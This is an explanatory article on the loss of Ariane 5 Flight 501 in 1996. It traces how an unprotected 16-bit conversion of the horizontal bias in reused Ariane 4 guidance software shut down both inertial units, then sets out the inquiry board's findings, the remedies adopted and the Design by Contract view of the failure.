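# The loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501 and the reuse of software outside the conditions it was built for

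## The flight and the failure of its guidance units

Ariane 5 Flight 501 was the first flight of Ariane 5, a European rocket built to carry heavy satellites into orbit. The rocket took off from Kourou in French Guiana on the morning of 4 June 1996, carrying four scientific satellites, and broke up about half a minute later. The fault was in the software of its guidance units; the engines had worked normally. Engineers had reused this software almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked well. On Ariane 5, one number in the software grew too large, and both guidance units shut down.

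The accident has become a standard case in arguments about what people need to check when they reuse working software in a new setting. The same question now comes up for AI components. Specialists largely agree on what happened on board but disagree about which mistake to blame.

Three terms from that argument are useful from the start. A component's *environment* is everything outside it that affects it. For a guidance unit, this includes the vehicle, its trajectory and the other software on board. A *precondition* is a stated condition that must hold before anyone uses a piece of software. An *implicit assumption* is a condition on the environment that a component needs but its specification does not state.

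### The rockets and their guidance

Both rockets belonged to the European Space Agency (ESA), which had delegated managing the Ariane 5 programme to the French space agency, CNES. Ariane 4 could lift satellites of roughly 2 to 5 tonnes, and it won 60% of the launch market, according to *Ariane 5* (Weyand, 2003), a seminar paper on the accident. But satellites were getting heavier, so ESA decided on a successor that would lift two large ones at a time. The new rocket took ten years and 7 billion dollars to produce, according to *Sometimes a Bug Is More Than a Nuisance* (Gleick, 1996), an article in the New York Times Magazine.

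Ariane 5 was a different vehicle rather than a stretched Ariane 4. It had a main stage with a single large engine, the Vulcain, and a solid-fuel booster on each side. ESA's *The first Ariane-5 flight did not result in validation of Europe's new launcher* (1996), issued on the day of the accident, described the design as entirely new and its engines as ten times as powerful as those of the Ariane 4 series.

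The guidance unit, however, was not a new design. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) describes it as practically the same as the one then flying on Ariane 4, particularly in its software. That report, the main source for what follows, is the work of an independent inquiry board that ESA and CNES set up after the accident, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions.

The guidance unit is the inertial reference system, or SRI after its French name. It measures the rocket's attitude (which way it points) and movement without external signals. Laser gyroscopes sense rotation, accelerometers sense acceleration, and a computer inside the SRI converts their readings into angles and velocities. The sensors form a "strap-down" platform, which is fixed rigidly to the vehicle and turns with it, so the computer must continually calculate which way is up.

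The SRI sends its results over a databus, a shared data line, to the on-board computer (OBC), which runs the flight program. The OBC compares the rocket's attitude, the direction it is pointing, with the intended one and swivels the nozzles of the boosters and the main engine to correct any difference. A rocket needs this correction constantly. In a talk four months after the accident, the computer scientist Gérard Berry compared a rocket to a soft broom with a big motor pushing it from below (published as Berry (1996), in *Logiciels*). If the attitude data stop, the OBC cannot work out how to steer.

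An SRI senses only changes, so it needs a starting point, which alignment provides. While the rocket stands on the pad, the accelerometers measure only gravity, which gives the vertical, and the gyroscopes measure only the Earth's rotation, which the software uses to work out where north is. Filtering the noise out of these measurements is slow, so a normal alignment takes 45 minutes or more. The method depends on the rocket standing still in a known place. After lift-off, the alignment function treats the rocket's real movements as sensor errors, and its results become meaningless.

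Ariane 5 carried two SRIs with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a "hot" back-up so that the OBC could switch over at once if the active unit failed. There were also two OBCs. A second unit protects well against parts that wear out or break at random, because two such failures in the same short flight are very unlikely. But a fault in the software that both units share can disable both, and later critics of the design have strongly criticised this weakness.

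### From ignition to break-up

Poor visibility delayed the launch by about an hour. The board counted all its times from H0, the start of the main engine's ignition sequence, at 09:33:59 local time. The rocket lifted off when the solid boosters lit, 7.5 seconds after H0 according to ESA's bulletin of 6 June, *Flight 501 failure* (1996). Many retellings confuse H0 with lift-off. For instance, *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) puts the break-up 39 seconds after lift-off, but it came 39 seconds after H0, about 31 seconds into the flight.

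The SRIs went into flight mode at H0 minus 3 seconds. The alignment function was set to run for another 50 seconds, until H0 plus 47 seconds, or about 40 seconds into the flight. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, which was carried over from earlier Arianes, where it allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown.

Nothing went wrong in the first half-minute of flight. According to ESA, at H0 plus 37 seconds the rocket was 3,500 metres up and moving at 857 kilometres an hour, about 0.7 times the speed of sound.

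At H0 plus 36.7 seconds, the alignment software in the back-up SRI tried to convert a number that was too large for its new format. The processor raised an exception, the signal that it could not carry out an operation. The specification required an SRI to respond to any exception by reporting the failure on the databus, storing the details in a memory chip and shutting down its processor. The back-up did so. About 0.05 seconds later, the active SRI hit the same error in the same software and also shut down, leaving the rocket without guidance.

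The OBC processed SRI data in cycles of 72 milliseconds. When the active SRI failed, the OBC could not switch to the back-up, which had failed during the previous cycle. Part of the data now coming from the active SRI was a diagnostic bit pattern, a coded report on the failure. The OBC could not distinguish this pattern from measurements and used it as flight data in its steering calculations, where it indicated a large attitude deviation that had not occurred. The OBC commanded a large correction. The booster nozzles swung to their limits, and the main engine's nozzle followed slightly later.

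The rocket turned sharply. Its angle of attack, the angle between its long axis and the oncoming air, passed 20 degrees, and at about H0 plus 39 seconds the aerodynamic load tore the boosters away from the main stage. The breaking of the links between them triggered the self-destruct system, as designed. The break-up came little more than two seconds after the first shutdown. Debris fell over about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna east of the pad.

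Lions treats the mission as lost from the moment both SRIs had stopped. An SRI cannot simply restart in flight, because working out the attitude again from scratch is too difficult on a moving vehicle, and without attitude data the OBC could not have kept the rocket on course. The misread bit pattern produced the violent turn, but it probably affected little beyond how quickly the rocket broke up.

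Estimates of the cost differ, and none comes with a breakdown. Le Lann gives 1.9 billion French francs, about 0.37 billion dollars, plus a one-year delay to the programme. Press reports put the loss at half a billion dollars. Berry mentioned "five billion" in passing, presumably in francs, which would be close to a billion dollars at Le Lann's exchange rate and looks like a figure of speech. Later official figures cover different things. BTW Media reports that ESA put the financial impact up to the end of Ariane 5's qualification at 288 million ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro). It also reports that ESA approved a mission to replace the four satellites, which Gleick describes as uninsured, within a budget of 214 million ECU. A few hundred million dollars is about as precise as the evidence allows. The design survived the failure, and DLR's *Ariane 5*, a page by the German space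 agency, credits the rocket with more than 75 successful launches in a row later in its career.

### The number that did not fit

The number was the horizontal bias (BH), which the alignment function calculates to indicate how precise the alignment is over time. Its value depends on the horizontal velocity that the platform senses. A rocket on its pad has no horizontal velocity, so if the platform senses some, the alignment is slightly off. In flight the horizontal velocity is real, and BH grows with it.

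The SRI software held BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. A floating-point number stores an exponent, as in scientific notation, so 64 bits can represent values with more than 300 digits before the decimal point. A 16-bit signed integer has only 2^16 = 65,536 possible values, half of them negative, and runs from −32,768 to 32,767. Trying to convert a number outside that range produces what the board calls an Operand Error.

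The board's public report describes the conversion but prints no code. The line itself appears in Miné (2012), in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a Paris course on program analysis, which takes it from a 2010 talk by the computer scientist J.-J. Lévy. It is in Ada, a programming language common in aerospace. With plain English names in place of its abbreviations, it amounts to this:

```
stored_BH := relabel_as_unsigned (to_16_bit_integer ((1.0 / LSB) * BH))
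```

The innermost step multiplies the floating-point value `BH` by `1.0 / LSB`. `LSB`, short for "least significant bit" and named `C_M_LSB_BH` in the original, is the amount of `BH` that one step of the integer represents, so the multiplication turns `BH` into a count of steps. The next function, `TDB.T_ENTIER_16S` in the original (*entier* is French for integer), converts the count to a 16-bit signed integer, and the error occurred in this conversion. The outermost function, to judge by its original name, `UC_16S_EN_16NS`, only relabels the sixteen bits as an unsigned number for storage.

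So the conversion works only if

−32,768 ≤ BH / LSB ≤ 32,767.

If, to use invented figures, one step stood for 0.01 units of BH, a BH of 300 would become 30,000 and fit, but a BH of 330 would become 33,000 and fail. A coarser step would have let BH grow further before the conversion failed, but the stored value would have been less precise. The line gives the constant only by name, so a reader cannot tell from the code alone how large BH could safely become, or at what velocity it would reach that limit.

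Gleick describes the converted number as the rocket's sideways velocity, which is a common simplification. The number was a scaled alignment result that depended on that velocity, so the overflow did not require the velocity itself to reach 32,767 in any particular unit.

A few lines away, the same program checks the range of a related variable, the vertical bias (BV), before storing it. *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management* (palm123, 2020), an article on a French free-software site, reproduces a scan of the source code that shows both variables. The program first converts the scaled BV value to a 32-bit integer, which can hold a much larger range of values. If the result is above 32,767, the program stores 32,767; if it is below −32,768, it stores −32,768; otherwise, it converts the value to 16 bits. A BV that is too large is therefore stored incorrectly but does not stop the computer.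 BH had no such check because the engineers, who wanted to limit the load on the SRI's processor, had reasoned that it would stay well within range.

On Lions's account, the same check on BH should have saved the flight, because alignment results serve no purpose after lift-off and a wrong BH would have harmed nothing. Le Lann, however, writes that the SRI passed BH to the OBC, where it determined the nozzle commands. If so, a BH stuck at its maximum might have disturbed the steering. The board's description is safer to rely on, because the board had examined the code itself, while Le Lann worked from the board's published findings.

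The engineers' reasoning had been sound for Ariane 4, where BH could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight and there was margin to spare. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and followed a different path, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. Its SRIs failed some 29 seconds after lift-off, ten seconds before the alignment function would have switched itself off. If the build-up was steady, Ariane 5 passed Ariane 4's 40-second velocity after only 8 seconds and had between three and four times that velocity when the SRIs failed. This is a rough estimate, since real trajectories are less regular and the board published no values of BH to compare, but it suggests that the old margin was generous and that Ariane 5 exceeded it.

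### How the board established the cause

The guidance system came under suspicion almost immediately. Telemetry, the measurements a rocket radios to the ground, had continued until H0 plus 42 seconds. It showed the engines working normally, both SRIs failing almost together and the nozzles swinging to their limits. Two days after the accident, ESA was already pointing to the rocket's electrical and software system.

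The telemetry, however, included failure details only from the back-up SRI, because the designers had provided for sending them only from whichever unit failed first. The details from the active unit, whose output had steered the rocket, were stored only in the unit itself. Search teams found both SRIs in the wreckage. ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996), a second bulletin with the same heading, announced that inspection of the recovered equipment had by 14 June revealed a malfunction of the inertial platforms. The rule that a failing SRI must shut down, which had led to the loss of the rocket, also required the unit to store the failure details first. Investigators could therefore read out the memory and determine exactly what the software had been doing when it stopped.

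The board also reviewed the source code and found it consistent with this sequence of events. Investigators then ran the SRI software on a ground computer, in a simulated environment that included the actual trajectory data from Flight 501, and it failed in the same way. The simulation alone would have shown only that the software could fail on this trajectory, but the memory readout confirmed that this failure had occurred on 4 June.

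From H0 plus 22 seconds, the hydraulic pressure in the mechanism that moves the main engine's nozzle fluctuated about ten times a second. Lions calls this significant and not yet fully explained, but the board judged that it had no bearing on the loss. The board had not reviewed the whole launcher, and it kept the more detailed technical material in a separate report with restricted circulation. It still regarded the chain of events as established beyond reasonable doubt, and that confidence seems justified because the memory contents, the code and the simulation all agree. Le Lann rejects the board's diagnosis of a software error but uses its account of the failure sequence as the starting point for a different diagnosis.

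## The inquiry board's view that an agreed assumption was hidden from review

The board's formal verdict attributes the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software" of the SRI, and adds that the programme's reviews and tests lacked the analysis that could have revealed them. The body of Lions explains how these errors arose. Engineers had foreseen that some numbers might not fit their formats but decided, with the project partners' agreement, that BH would always fit. That decision relied on an assumption about how the rocket would fly, and the board believed outside reviewers had little chance of finding that assumption.

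The board's nine members came from academic institutions, defence agencies and aerospace companies in five countries, and they finished their report in about five weeks. They relied on documents and presentations from the project teams. The committee that advised them included staff from ESA, CNES and Aérospatiale, the programme's "industrial architect", which coordinated the engineering of the whole rocket. The recovered memory and the code confirm the technical sequence, so these circumstances matter mainly for the reasons behind old decisions, where the board often had to depend on what the teams told it.

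### Seven variables at risk

While designing the SRI software, engineers analysed every operation that could raise an exception, particularly conversions from floating-point numbers to integers, the kind of operation that later failed. They found seven variables that could cause an Operand Error and added protection to four, presumably including the vertical bias (BV). They left BH and two others unprotected.

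The project teams told the board that they had left three of the seven variables unprotected because of a limit on processor load. The SRI's computer worked in basic cycles of one millisecond and had to finish its calculations on time. The project had therefore set a maximum workload target of 80%, and every extra check would have added to the load. The board did not publish how much load the three missing checks would have added, so it is hard to judge how much the engineers gained by omitting them.

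The engineers wanted to leave some variables unprotected because of the target. They justified choosing these three by arguing that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. A physically limited quantity cannot leave its range whatever the rocket does, just as a compass bearing cannot exceed 360 degrees. A quantity with a large margin could exceed its limit but in practice stays far below it.

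The Lions report does not specify which argument the engineers applied to BH. Only the argument from a large margin could have worked, because a rocket on its way to orbit keeps gaining horizontal velocity. BH would stay small only if the alignment function stopped before the rocket was moving fast. The engineers were therefore relying on how long the function ran after lift-off and how quickly the rocket gained horizontal velocity, neither of which a reader could find in the line of code itself.

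A simplified example, with invented growth curves, shows how large the margin could have been on Ariane 4. Suppose that BH starts from zero at lift-off and grows in proportion to time, five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4. Suppose also that on Ariane 5 it reaches the limit, L, after 30 seconds. Then, with t in seconds after lift-off:

Ariane 5: BH = L × t / 30

Ariane 4: BH = L × t / 150

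On Ariane 4, BH would need 150 seconds to reach the limit, but the alignment function runs only until about t = 40. At that point BH is about 27% of the limit, which as a 16-bit integer would be roughly 8,700 out of a possible 32,767. A rocket that built up horizontal velocity three and a half times as fast as Ariane 4 would still stay below the limit for those 40 seconds, but Ariane 5, at five times, would not.

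Rockets climb almost vertically at first and then tilt over, so their horizontal velocity does not grow at a constant rate. If BH grew with the square of time instead, the same calculation would put Ariane 4 at about 36% of the limit after 40 seconds. The exact figure depends on the curve, but Ariane 4 stays well below the limit under either assumption.

The engineers' conclusion was therefore correct for Ariane 4, although they may never have demonstrated it. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. It also concluded that, when the engineers made the decision, nobody had analysed or fully understood what values BH could take if alignment continued after lift-off. The engineers seem to have had a large margin without knowing its size or what it depended on.

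Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed on which variables to protect, but the board found no reference to a justification in the source code. A reader of the code would have seen a check on BV and none on BH, with no explanation nearby. The board thought the amount of documentation had obscured the assumption from external review, though nobody had meant to hide it.

The heads of both agencies accepted that responsibility was shared. Tim Furniss of Flight International quoted the CNES chairman, Alain Bensoussan, as saying "We are all at fault" about the team of contractors that CNES and Aérospatiale led. Joint agreement probably also made the assumption harder to catch, because the main partners took part in the later reviews and some of them had already accepted the reasoning about BH.

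### Why alignment continued after lift-off

A large BH could stop the SRI only because the alignment function was still running in flight. The requirement to keep it running was more than ten years old and came from the countdown of earlier Arianes. On Ariane 4, the SRI entered flight mode 9 seconds before H0. At 5 seconds before H0, the rocket began other events that took several hours to reset. If the countdown stopped between these times, the launch team could hope to resume it soon, but only if the SRIs were still aligned. Otherwise, a short launch window might close before they had aligned again.

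The designers therefore let alignment continue for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode. They based this period on the time the ground equipment needed to regain full control of the rocket after a hold. The board calls such a hold rather unlikely, but the feature proved useful once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

If there was no hold in the countdown, the function kept running after lift-off. It had no use in flight on Ariane 4 either, and the board doubts that alignment should run after lift-off on any rocket. Stopping the function at lift-off would have kept the benefit of a quick restart, because a team can only hold a countdown while the rocket is on the pad.

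Ariane 5 has a different preparation sequence and did not need the quick restart. The project kept the function "for commonality reasons". The board presumes that engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless someone proved a change necessary. This caution is generally sensible, since any change can introduce errors and requires new tests. But unchanged software is not necessarily safe when the rocket flies a different trajectory, as Ariane 5 did.

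In *Ariane notes*, an email about a paper by board member Colin O'Halloran, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2005) adds history missing from the board's report. According to Ladkin, the original Ariane 4 unit used mechanical gyroscopes, and its quick-alignment function was written in assembler, a language close to the processor's own instructions. Engineers later switched to more reliable laser gyroscopes and rewrote the function in Ada. The calculation that overflowed made little sense for laser gyroscopes, and the board's best guess was that it dated from the mechanical ones.

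If that guess is right, the calculation had lost its purpose before Ariane 5, and engineers had kept it because it was in the old requirements. Ladkin concludes that the case involved reuse of requirements, not of software. His conclusion fits the change of gyroscopes, for which engineers wrote new code, but it fits the change of rocket less well, since the software passed from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5 almost unchanged.

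O'Halloran, whom Ladkin quotes, is also more forgiving about the decision to keep quick alignment. The engineers who wrote the SRI's requirements may not have been able to foresee that Ariane 5 would not need it, because later design decisions could have made it redundant. On that reading, keeping the function was reasonable at first, and the mistake was that nobody reconsidered it once the countdown for Ariane 5 was settled.

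### Tests without the Ariane 5 trajectory

The programme had several opportunities to discover the problem before the flight. Engineers qualified the flight control system (showed that it was fit for use) at four levels: individual equipment, on-board computer (OBC) software, the stages of the rocket and the complete system. At each level they checked what they could not check at the level before, so that the tests would eventually cover everything. This required the people at each level to know exactly what earlier tests had left out. The software level covered only the OBC's program, and the inertial reference system (SRI) and its software counted as equipment.

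The equipment tests of the SRI were rigorous and in some respects went beyond what engineers expected on Ariane 5. But nobody tested whether the unit would behave correctly through the Ariane 5 countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. Although a laboratory cannot reproduce the accelerations of a launch, testers can feed simulated accelerometer signals into the unit while a turntable rotates it to imitate the rocket's turns. The board states categorically that such a test, by the supplier or at acceptance, would have exposed the failure.

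The test was missing mainly because the SRI's specification, which set out what the unit had to do, did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory. The partners had jointly agreed to leave the trajectory out. The board considers this omission even more important than the lack of trajectory data in the original analysis of the variables, but its public report gives no reason for the agreement. Without the trajectory, the supplier could meet every requirement in the specification and still deliver a unit that would fail on the first flight.

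The system specification of the SRI also did not list the operational restrictions that resulted from how its designers had built it, so the engineers responsible for the rocket were not told its limits. One such restriction might have been that the unit would work only up to a certain horizontal velocity while alignment was running. The board wants a declaration of such restrictions to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and believes it would have revealed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the engineers responsible for the SRI had not been required to consider.

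### The decision to leave the real units out of the simulations

The other main opportunity was the Functional Simulation Facility at the industrial architect's site, where engineers ran many closed-loop tests of complete flights. In a closed-loop test, a component's outputs change the state of the simulated vehicle, which is then fed back to the component. For example, if the OBC commands the nozzles to swivel, the simulated rocket turns, and the next attitude data reflect the turn. The simulations covered the planned trajectory, trajectories with disturbances in the rocket or the atmosphere, and equipment failures.

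These tests used many pieces of real equipment, but specially written software modules replaced the two SRIs and supplied their data. Such a module can produce correct attitudes and velocities for the whole flight without the real unit's alignment function. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the press release that accompanied the board's report, confirms that the simulations did not take that function into account. Engineers did, however, connect a real SRI to the OBC in some open-loop tests, in which nothing is fed back. The board understood these to be checks of the electrical connection and basic databus communication.

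The original plan had been different. Engineers had considered two ways of including the real SRIs. They could mount a unit on a table that rotated about three axes, so that its gyroscopes sensed real rotation, and simulate only the accelerometer signals. This would be accurate but expensive. Or they could simulate the signals from both kinds of sensor, which was cheaper and depended more on the quality of the simulation. Either way, the tests would have run all of the SRI's software and much of its electronics. The project chose the cheaper method, but in 1992 it dropped the real SRIs from the closed-loop tests altogether, for four reasons:

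- The SRIs should count as fully qualified after the equipment tests.
- The OBC's navigation software depended on very precise SRI measurements, and the electronics that produced the test signals could not achieve that precision.
- Engineers could simulate failures of the SRI only with a model, not with real equipment.
- The SRI worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which complicated the electronics between them and might reduce precision further.

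The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but disagreed with the decision. It argued that a system test should also show that the whole system works for its particular application. It saw "a definite risk" in assuming that equipment tests or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated something as critical as the SRI. The board would rather have accepted less accurate simulations and met the other goals of the test, since engineers could demonstrate the precision of the guidance by analysis and computer simulation.

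This criticism seems right for all four reasons. The equipment tests had never included the Ariane 5 trajectory, so they could not replace a test that did. The board's rule is that engineers may replace equipment with a simulator only after checking carefully that earlier tests have covered everything the simulator leaves out. The two arguments about precision are sound for navigation, where small errors add up, but detecting an overflow takes much less precision. In the example with steady growth, BH on Ariane 5 would have reached 133% of the limit by the end of the 40 seconds, and an error of a few per cent in the test signals would hardly have hidden that. The need to simulate failures was a reason to use a model in some tests, but engineers could still have used the real unit in others.

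The board states that the missing equipment test *would* have exposed the failure, but says only that including the SRI in the system simulations *could* have done so. This may be because the overflow depended on timing. A simulation that began at lift-off, with alignment already switched off, would have missed it even with a real SRI.

Reviews were the last safeguard and, in the board's view, the most important. The board concedes that reviewers in a programme of this size deal with thousands of potential failures and that a design error of this type is hard to spot. Still, the reviewers had not fully analysed the limits of the SRI software, had not realised that the tests could not expose them, and had not considered what might happen if alignment ran during flight. The board therefore calls the review process a contributory factor in the failure.

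### Presuming software to be faulty

When the overflow caused the alignment function to fail, the attitude calculations in both SRIs were still usable, but the specification required the processor to shut down after any exception. The board concluded that the decision to shut down the processor "finally proved fatal". It does not blame the supplier, which had only followed the specification.

The board traces the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures, which a back-up unit can handle. But an error in shared software can cause a common-mode failure, in which several redundant units fail for the same reason. The shutdown rule makes such a failure worse by switching off working hardware, as it did with two units on Flight 501.

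The board thought the rule reflected a more general attitude that software is correct until someone shows that it is at fault. It had reason to believe that engineers had taken the same view elsewhere in the Ariane 5 software. The board argued instead that software should be assumed faulty until the best currently accepted methods can show that it is correct.

The board's principle would have required anyone who wanted to leave BH unprotected to show that it stayed within range on Ariane 5. Under the old attitude, an engineer who wanted to protect BH, or to test the SRI on the new trajectory, would have had to show that something was wrong. The principle also affects design, because even well-tested software may contain errors. The board wanted engineers to identify critical software in detail, confine the effects of exceptions and plan back-ups for software failures as well as hardware failures.

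One way to confine an exception is to stop only the task in which it occurs. On Flight 501, the SRI could have stopped alignment and continued to calculate attitude. The board also wanted every sensor to keep sending the best data it could. On its own, that advice is risky, because a unit with a broken gyroscope could go on steering the rocket while a healthy back-up is available. The OBC must therefore still receive each unit's fault reports. Best-effort data are most useful when both units have reported a fault and the rocket would otherwise have no guidance.

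### The recommendations and the corrective programme

The board made fourteen recommendations (R1 to R14), eight of which concern how assumptions arise, stay hidden or do damage. R5 comes closest to the board's diagnosis. In it, the board asks the programme to review all flight software, identify every implicit assumption in the code or its justification documents about the values that equipment will supply, and check those assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use. (Justification documents record why engineers consider a design decision acceptable.) For BH, a reviewer would also have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory, and in R10 the board asks for trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

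R5 also calls for engineers to verify the range of every internal variable. Tests can show only that a variable stayed in range on the runs tested. Static analysis can cover far more cases because it computes facts about all possible runs of a program without running it. But it too needs realistic limits on the inputs, which for BH come from the trajectory.

R9 asks for review participants from outside the project and for reviews that "consider the substance of arguments" instead of checking that someone has carried out a verification. In the case of BH, the project could truthfully have reported that it had analysed every risky conversion and that the partners had agreed on the result. A reviewer would have had to ask why BH had a large margin before discovering that the margin depended on the rocket.

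ESA and CNES accepted all the recommendations. The fullest account of what they did is de Dalmau and Gigou (1997), *Ariane-5: Learning from Flight 501 and Preparing for 502*, an article by two members of ESA's Ariane department. It describes a plan of more than 40 detailed actions. The table lists the eight recommendations with the corresponding actions, some of which were still under way when the article appeared in February 1997.

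| | What the board recommended | What the programme did or planned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | Switch off alignment immediately after lift-off, and run no function in flight unless it is needed | Removed alignment and all other unneeded functions from the SRI's operation in flight |
| R2 | Build a test facility with as much real equipment as feasible, and run complete closed-loop simulations before every mission | Equipped the simulation facility to run tests with a real SRI processor and with gyroscopes on a turntable |
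| R3 | Do not let any sensor stop sending its best available data | Changed the SRI's exception handling to avoid a shutdown, and made it hold the last valid values if one occurs anyway |
| R4 | Review the software in each item of equipment separately, and state all restrictions on the item's use | Began qualification reviews of existing software, after recording its limits in flight and the ways it could fail |
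| R5 | Identify implicit assumptions, and verify the ranges of variables | Started a critical reappraisal of all software, including software embedded in equipment |
| R9 | Include outsiders in reviews, and examine the substance of arguments | Brought outside software experts into the project reviews |
| R10 | Include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements | Arranged for equipment teams to receive normal and degraded trajectories, and planned to simulate actual trajectories on the SRI's electronics |
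| R12 | Give justification documents the same attention as code, and keep the two consistent | Set out to verify, and where possible improve, all justification documents |

The first action alone would have prevented this overflow, since the conversion of BH was part of the alignment function. Most of the others were meant to catch undiscovered errors. The remaining recommendations included better failure data in the telemetry, a wider definition of critical components and clearer responsibilities among the partners.

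Two of the changes addressed the cause of the board's complaint, and one of these concerned how the work was organised. De Dalmau and Gigou explain that the project used to manage each item of equipment as a single unit, including any software inside it. Embedded software therefore appeared only in the equipment's functional specifications, and people working on the rest of the rocket knew too little about the software's detailed design. This helps to explain why BH went unnoticed, since a functional specification describes what a guidance unit must deliver, and BH was an internal value that the rocket did not need in flight.

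The project now began to give embedded software its own specifications and reviews. ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) announced that Aérospatiale, the industrial architect, would also become the "software architect". It had to approve the specifications and test plans for software inside equipment and examine how using that software would affect the whole rocket. Aérospatiale did not supply the SRI, but it knew the rocket well enough to judge the software inside it and now had a duty to do so.

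The other change was to testing. Previously, each level of tests checked what earlier levels could not. In July 1996 ESA announced that tests of equipment, stages and the complete system would deliberately overlap. This costs more because engineers test some things twice, but a mistaken belief about what an earlier test covered is less likely to leave something untested. The 1992 decision had rested on such a belief.

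The review also led to changes beyond the SRI. According to de Dalmau and Gigou, the back-up OBC would no longer shut off its processor after an anomaly. The programme decided to catalogue all the information that could pass over the databus between the OBC and other equipment. This precaution is directly relevant to the failure, in which the OBC processed a diagnostic pattern as flight data. Engineers also examined whether a mission could continue in a reduced mode after both units of a redundant pair had failed. The system-level software analysis found no fundamental problem.

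All this took longer than the agencies had expected. In September 1996 they were aiming for a second launch in mid-April 1997. ESA's *Ariane 502 launch campaign* (1997) moved the date to mid-September to allow more work on operating margins and on flying with degraded equipment. ESA's *Ariane 502, final steps before launch* (1997) then postponed it to mid-October at the earliest, because engineers needed more time to verify the control loop and qualify the flight program.

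Flight 502 lifted off on 30 October 1997 and placed its test payloads in orbit, as ESA's *Ariane 5, a new success story begins* (1997) reported the same day. The flight was only a limited test of the new review procedures, because with alignment switched off, BH could no longer cause a failure even if the reviews had been poor. ESA's *Ariane-502* (1998) concluded from detailed data analysis that the rocket had performed well overall. The most significant anomaly was an excessive roll torque, which twisted the rocket about its long axis while the main stage was firing.

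## The view that the software was reused without a contract

The board found mistakes in specification, testing, review and exception handling. In *Design by Contract*, a two-page column in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) argue that the most important mistake was reusing the alignment software without a precise statement of the conditions it needed, which left nobody working on Ariane 5 with a clear prompt to check whether BH would still fit into 16 bits. Jean-Marc Jézéquel was a researcher at the French laboratory IRISA. Bertrand Meyer worked for EiffelSoft, the company behind Eiffel, a programming language with built-in support for the remedy they recommend. Meyer therefore had a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the argument relies on the board's published findings, so readers can check it.

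### Ruling out the usual explanations

Jézéquel and Meyer reach their conclusion by elimination. In a longer version of the column on the Eiffel website, they first reject incompetence as an explanation because the software teams had organised their work carefully and followed accepted industry practice. They also reject bad management because the programme had systematic procedures for documentation and validation. They concede that good managers might have spotted the problem in time, but that is true of almost any technical problem.

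Jézéquel and Meyer don't blame the programming language, because Ada lets programmers catch exceptions and the engineers could have used that feature for BH, the horizontal bias variable. They don't blame the design either, because the analysis that ruled out an overflow was right for the Ariane 4 trajectory. They also think engineers who have proved that something cannot happen are entitled not to check for it, since a program that checked for every possible and impossible event would never do useful work.

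They accept that the programme could have done more testing but point out that nobody can test everything, and that the only fully realistic test of a rocket is a launch. That leaves reuse as the explanation, but because reusing old code is not wrong in itself, they narrow the diagnosis to a "reuse specification error", meaning that the code came without a precise specification. They write that the 16-bit requirement appeared in an obscure part of a mission document but not in the code. The Lions report supports the point about the code but does not identify a document that stated the limit.

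Two steps in this argument are weaker than they look. The engineers had reasoned that BH would stay in range but had probably not proved it. Nobody can test everything, but that is a poor excuse for not testing the SRI on the one trajectory it was about to fly. Still, both weaknesses are consistent with the argument's conclusion. An engineer who had to write down the limit on BH would have had to ask what kept BH below it, and the test was missing mainly because the specification was incomplete.

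The web versions of the column also misdescribe the conversion. The printed column correctly describes a conversion from a 64-bit floating-point number, but the version on the Eiffel site describes one from a 64-bit integer. *Put it in the contract* (1997), the version on IRISA's site, repeats this error and also describes the result as an unsigned integer with a limit of 2^16. All three versions wrongly state that the exception crashed the on-board computers, which kept running and steered the rocket with bad data. The argument still holds, because it requires only a number with a limit and a new rocket that exceeds it.

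### What a software contract contains

Design by Contract is a method of dividing responsibility between a piece of software and the code that uses it. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) introduces it with the example of a courier service in Paris. The client must provide a package of at most 5 kilograms and at most 2 metres in each dimension, and must pay 100 francs. In return, the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the package weighs 8 kilograms, the courier has no obligation to the client.

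In software, the supplier is a routine, a named piece of code that does one job, and the client is the code that calls it. The precondition is what the client must ensure before the call, and the postcondition is what the routine guarantees when it finishes. A violated precondition is therefore a bug in the client, and a violated postcondition is a bug in the routine. A third condition, the invariant, must hold before and after every call to a group of related routines. For example, in a program that stores family trees, everyone listed as a person's child must have that person listed as a parent.

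Meyer wants exactly one party to be responsible for each condition. Either the precondition states it and the client must ensure it, or the routine must deal with bad values itself. Meyer opposes having both parties check, because redundant checks make software more complex and give it more ways to go wrong. The SRI software followed this rule for the vertical bias (BV), since it dealt with values that were too large. Nobody was responsible for BH, because the program did not handle excessive values and no precondition required anyone else to prevent them.

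A client has to guarantee a precondition but does not have to test it before every call if the circumstances already ensure that it holds. The engineers had left BH unchecked in the SRI to limit the load on the processor. A written precondition would have added nothing to that load if they had switched off checking in flight. People on the ground would have had to make sure that BH stayed in range.

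Meyer also has a "No Hidden Clauses" rule, under which a client who meets all the stated conditions is entitled to the result. The limit on BH was a hidden clause, so the Ariane 5 team could satisfy every condition in the SRI's specification and still lose both units in flight.

### The precondition on horizontal bias

Jézéquel and Meyer show how the missing condition would look in Eiffel:

```
convert (horizontal_bias: DOUBLE): INTEGER is
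    require
        horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
    do
        ...
    ensure
        ...
    end
```

`DOUBLE` is Eiffel's name for a 64-bit floating-point number. The precondition follows `require`, and the postcondition, left blank here, would follow `ensure`. In the SRI's code, `Maximum_bias` would be 32,767 × LSB, the largest BH that fits after scaling. A complete precondition would also need a lower limit, because a large negative BH would cause the same error.

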